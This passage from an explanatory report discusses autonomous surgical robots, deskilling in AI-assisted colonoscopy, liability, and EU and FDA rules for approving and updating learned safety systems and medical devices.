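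Kim and colleagues then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Each run involved 17 tasks, and the robot corrected itself about six times per run on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one recorded example, the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once, and the upper network redirected it to one. The robot was slower than a human surgeon, but The Robot Report describes the results as comparable with an expert's.

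### What eight successes establish

After eight successes in a row, the testing rule used earlier gives 95% confidence only that the robot succeeds at least 69% of the time on similar specimens (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Surgeons in the US remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would affect about 700 patients. Ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence would take nearly 3,000 successes in a row.

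The length of the procedure makes this harder. If failures are independent, a robot that completes each of 17 tasks 99% of the time completes all of them only 84% of the time. Limiting failures to one operation in 1,000 would require a failure rate of about one in 17,000 attempts at each task.

Johns Hopkins is building robots that recover from small mistakes instead of trying to prevent every one. All of the about 48 corrections across the eight runs worked, which supports this approach. But it helps only with mistakes the robot can correct, such as a clip applier that has missed and can be repositioned, and not with a cut through the wrong duct.

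The specimens were also easier to operate on than patients. A gallbladder on a bench doesn't move with the patient's breathing, and a cut artery in it doesn't bleed. SRT-H still performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but this tested only whether it could handle the appearance of blood.

### Learned surgery in live animals

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports a learned system that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four animals. A network trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms in operations on four other rabbits, and completed three of the four. With so few animals, the true success rate could be as low as 25%, at 95% confidence.

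Yee and colleagues do not describe the system as fully autonomous. A second network was meant to recognise the phase of the operation, but it failed with the camera used in the live operations, so the surgeon selected each phase. SRT-H's upper network does a similar job in bench tests, which is some reason to doubt that SRT-H's results would carry over directly to live patients.

The system cut tissue with an electric current, and the current could flow only if five conditions held:

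- the network's request was strong enough;
- it made the request twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- someone had armed the system;
- a human operator's interlock allowed it.

These conditions work much like a runtime monitor. The first four can prevent accidental or momentary activation, but none of them identifies the tissue between the jaws. Only the human operator could stop the robot from cutting the wrong thing.

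Yee and colleagues also compared 31 network designs in simulation and found that those whose predictions best matched the surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe when they controlled the robot. A developer who chose a design by its accuracy on recordings could therefore choose a dangerous one.

Cancer surgery is further behind. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a solid, tumour-like mass by itself. In one, the robot peeled a rubber mass off a soft pad.

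### Why a surgical robot cannot simply stop

Whether a surgical robot can stop safely depends on what it has done and what it is holding. Before the first cut, it can usually let go and withdraw. If it has cut an artery and the clip is slipping, stopping leaves the patient bleeding. An instrument holding a vessel closed must keep holding it. If an instrument is gripping tissue and the arm stays still while the patient breathes, the tissue may tear. The lungs and heart move close to the largest blood vessels, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that this will delay autonomous operations in the chest.

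A remotely controlled surgical robot can stop working for minutes during an operation. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian was using one to dissect a live pig's gallbladder when it stalled for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart its software. An artery bleeding at 200 millilitres a minute would lose 740 millilitres in that time, about 15% of the blood in an adult human.

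Axel Krieger, who leads the SRT-H work, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and finish the operation by hand. To do that, the surgeon has to be in the room or at a console, follow the operation closely enough to know what the robot has already clipped and cut, and have a clear view. The team also needs a way to remove the robot's instruments and has to keep ordinary ones within reach.

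Someone must also decide when to take over. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) set three criteria for this before the team operated on live animals. The team would stop using the robot if the animal's circulation became unstable, if they could not see or reach the tissue well enough, or if the robot's technical limits made it unsafe to continue. The first two criteria don't concern the robot, so a robot that monitors only its own faults would miss them.

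Control can also shift gradually between surgeon and robot. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites STAR as a system that shares control according to how certain the robot is. This works only if the robot becomes less certain when it is about to make a mistake, which trained models often fail to do.

All of this keeps a surgeon occupied for the whole operation. A supervised robot might still operate more consistently, but it would not relieve a shortage of surgeons unless one surgeon could safely supervise several robots.

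### Does the human backup stay competent?

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

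Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Nineteen experienced doctors took part. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it (145 of 648) in the three months after. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

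The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with nearly twice the work might have hurried, but the study did not record how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern.

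The same doctors' detection rate with the AI switched on supports that concern. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

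| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, and the size of any effect remains uncertain.

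If the Polish result is right, trials of AI in colonoscopy may make it look more useful than it is. These trials usually compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it, and some of the doctors in the second group may perform worse than they once did because they have become used to AI.

Colonoscopy is a mild test of whether doctors can still act as a backup to a machine, because the doctors in both studies kept handling the instrument themselves, and the Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI during the later period. A surgeon who mostly watched a robot would lose manual as well as visual practice, but would have to take over when an operation was going badly.

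### Who is liable for a mistake?

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. It is reasonable because the clinician makes no judgement about the images. The company can also estimate its risk, since the software does one task under a set routine and has a measured error rate. The clinic still has to follow the routine and refer the patients the software identifies.

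For surgical robots, responsibility stays with the surgeon. Lee and colleagues explain that at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon limits the risk by reviewing the plan and deciding which automated actions to allow. Holding the surgeon responsible is fair when they can judge the plan in advance, as with bone milling. It is much less fair at level 4, where the robot can change its plan during the operation. The surgeon may have only seconds to notice a mistake, and could be liable for it even if no one had time to prevent it.

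Lee and colleagues doubt that the FDA's current way of regulating robots will be adequate for those at levels 4 and 5. The FDA treats current robots as moderate-risk devices and clears most of them because they are similar to earlier models. Robots at levels 4 and 5 might instead need its most demanding form of approval. They might also count as practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA, so Lee and colleagues want the societies and the FDA to work out together how to evaluate them.

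## What becomes of a safety approval when the system changes after it?

A safety approval applies to the version that the assessors examined. When engineers change a press interlock, they can usually work out which parts of the safety argument the change affects and repeat only the tests for those parts. Retraining a neural network may change any of its responses, so engineers can't limit the retesting in the same way. What happens to the approval then depends on who changes the model and when.

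- A *locked model* stops learning before it goes on sale. Every copy stays as it was when the maker tested it.
- A *maker-updated model* changes when the maker retrains it and sends out a new version. Between updates it is locked.
- A *field-learning model* goes on adjusting itself in use, so two copies that started out identical may come to behave differently.

Even a locked model may stop performing well. If a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating different patients, the test results may no longer apply. Such changes in a model's inputs are usually called *data drift*. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA issued draft guidance in 2025 that covers the monitoring of devices for drift.

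Field learning also weakens the evidence from operating experience. Suppose 1,000 identical machines each run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Their combined 3 million hours are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If each machine has learned separately, engineers can't simply add up the hours. At the same confidence, one machine's 3,000 hours support a claim of only fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours, and even that assumes the machine has stopped changing. DGUV Test, the testing body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says continuously learning systems must not dangerously influence safety functions.

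### Europe's rule for machines that learn

The EU's new Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. For six categories of higher-risk product, an independent assessor called a *notified body* must check that the product meets these requirements.

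Four of the categories are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, and two concern machine learning. In the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), one of these two covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, and for these machines the compulsory assessment covers only those systems.

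Both categories depend on what the learned system does, so they can cover a network that stops a robot arm to protect people but not one that only plans the arm's movements.

Certificates issued under the old rules stay valid until they expire, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). If the new AI requirements apply to a certified product, its maker can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements, so the notified body doesn't have to reassess everything.

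### Does a locked model count as "self-evolving"?

A model that keeps learning in the field clearly falls under the clause. Most trained models are locked before use, and there is no official answer yet on whether the clause covers them. The Commission's guide to the regulation is still incomplete. In November 2026 the Commission released four approved chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts, but the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The finished guide will not be binding. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials said binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

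Industry sources disagree about whether the clause covers a locked model. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does because the model's behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning happened. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this reading. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal industry, argues the opposite, citing recital 55 of the regulation's preamble. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) considers the clause clear and opposes an industry request to postpone the compulsory assessments.

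The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the Austrian reading, since a locked model no longer evolves, but the purpose of the rule favours Intertek's. DGUV Forum (2025), a German accident insurance magazine, reports that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI that protects people from machines, and locking a network does not remove that difficulty. The Austrian reading would also leave the clause with very little to cover. Standards officials told the Commission's group in 2025 that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems at all, and systems that keep learning in the field must be rarer still.

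Until a court decides whether the clause applies, the cautious choice for the maker of a locked person-detector is to use a notified body. If the maker assumes it does not apply and the court disagrees, the product will have gone on sale without a required assessment.

Some changes after sale also require a new assessment. According to INRS's *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation from France's workplace safety institute, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and has to prepare new documents and a new conformity assessment. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on whether it requires new guards or protective devices, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. This is easier to judge for a bigger motor than for a retrained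 network, because nobody may know that the network needs extra protection until they have tested it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, which sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Both laws would have applied to a machine with an AI safety component. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It removed most of this overlap for machinery but kept medical devices under the AI Act.

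| | Machinery | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the AI Act's list of product laws | Moved from Section A to Section B | Stay in Section A |
| Source of the detailed AI duties | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them | AI Act, alongside medical device law |
| Start date | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Treatment of overlaps | The AI Act's detailed duties do not apply directly | The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duplicated duties it will limit |

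The amendment did not abolish the duties for machinery. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety components still starts in January 2027, before those requirements exist.

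In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the change for machinery and estimates that it will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The association complains that medical device companies still face overlapping duties.

The dispute over locked models also affects how the AI Act applies. The Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a locked person-detector falls outside the Machinery Regulation's learning clause and no other rule requires such an assessment, the Act's new requirements for high-risk systems may not apply to it either.

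For medical devices, the transitional rule gives makers a reason not to improve their products. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can go on selling that model without meeting them. If it then changes the design significantly, all the duties apply. A maker that knows of a weakness in an older device might therefore put off a redesign that would correct it.

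### Approving a change in advance

The FDA can approve certain future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. FDA staff have explained that the law allows this for all types of device, not only those with AI. The agency first proposed the idea for AI software in 2019, and its current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

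*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three required parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program expects clinics to buy a new camera. Its plan might look like this, though the numbers are invented.

1. *Permitted change.* The maker may retrain the network on photographs from the new camera. It may not add another disease.
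2. *Test.* The new version examines photographs of 400 people with the disease and 600 without it, none of whom the developers used in training. For sensitivity, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 82%. The plan sets a similar limit for false alarms.
3. *Risks.* A missed case delays treatment, so the maker keeps the old version ready and returns clinics to it if complaints rise.

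If the new version detects 352 of the 400 cases, its sensitivity is 88%, with an interval of about 85% to 91%, and it passes the sensitivity test. If it detects 332, its sensitivity is 83%, but the lower end of its interval is about 79%, so the maker can't release it under the plan. A version that also screened for glaucoma would need a new application, however well it performed.

A real update, to Fibresolve, followed much the same course. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those are missing, the software falls back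 to the first version. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure.

The team, which includes employees of the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed. The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old version about the other two. So an update that is better on average can still make the result worse for some patients.

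A test of this size can easily miss rare faults. If an update introduced an error that affected one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that none of the 300 would reveal it. Small losses can also add up over several updates. Three updates that each lost four points would lower sensitivity by 12 points, though no version would be more than 10 points worse than the one before it. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe this comparison as part of the framework.

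*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* also recommends change plans for algorithms that learn continuously. These plans are harder to arrange because the test needs a finished version, and a device that learns during use may never have one. Adaptive insulin controllers avoid part of the problem because engineers freeze the method of adaptation.

### How many devices have a plan?

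Two studies found that most AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but they differ on how many do. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, for 2024 alone. If both counts were right, only 15 devices with plans would have been authorised in 2023 and 2025 combined, so the studies probably identified devices or plans differently.

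In *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025), lawyers warned that preparing a plan takes a lot of work. The maker also has to foresee which changes it will want, which is easy for an added camera but hard for the fix to a fault nobody has discovered yet.

Users may not notice an update, and a doctor who has learned when to distrust the old version needs to know that it has been replaced. About three-quarters of the 43 plans explained how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the software itself.

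### New rules for every rocket flight

Rocket engineers keep the core software of a flight termination system fixed and validate a new file of rules for each mission. An FDA change plan is similar in that the manufacturer and the agency agree on the tests before a change is made. But a reviewer can read the rocket's new rules in their own file, and can't do the same for a retrained network because what it has learned is spread through the whole model. The tests therefore have to cover everything the network does, and people must supply the right answer for each patient or image.

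Machine builders can come closer to the rocket engineers' method by putting a fixed monitor around a learned planner and retraining only the planner. They still have to check that the monitor's assumptions hold for the new planner. For example, the arm will take longer to stop if the new planner has it lift heavier objects. The approach does not work when the learned model is itself the safety function, as with a network that detects people.

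### Should a known fault wait for approval?

The best argument for locking an approved system is that changes cause accidents. Changes were the primary cause of a fifth of the incidents in the British regulator's analysis, and a poorly tested late change contributed to the DART collision. The Deep Space 1 project had good reason to fly Remote Agent with a known fault rather than a poorly tested correction. An update can also reach every device within days, so a new fault may affect all users before anyone recognises it.

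*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the further concern that an algorithm learning in the field could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. When a maker issues an update, someone at least tests the new version before patients receive it.

But a locked device keeps its known faults. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval for AI devices sometimes takes more than a year. Suppose a fault injures two patients a month and a correction would take a year to approve. Waiting would lead to 24 injuries. An immediate update with a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that injured 40 people would cause two injuries on average, so the maker should release it. If the known fault injured only one patient a year, waiting would be safer, provided the review caught the new fault.

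Makers rarely know these numbers well, particularly the chance of a new fault. But the comparison shows that neither locking a system permanently nor updating it immediately can be right for every fault. Advance plans are most useful for changes that are foreseeable and easy to test, which excludes many urgent corrections.

Sometimes the maker can switch off the faulty function while it prepares the correction. The Control-IQ researchers turned off automatic dosing until patients had installed the corrected software. This works only if the device has a fallback that people can use safely.
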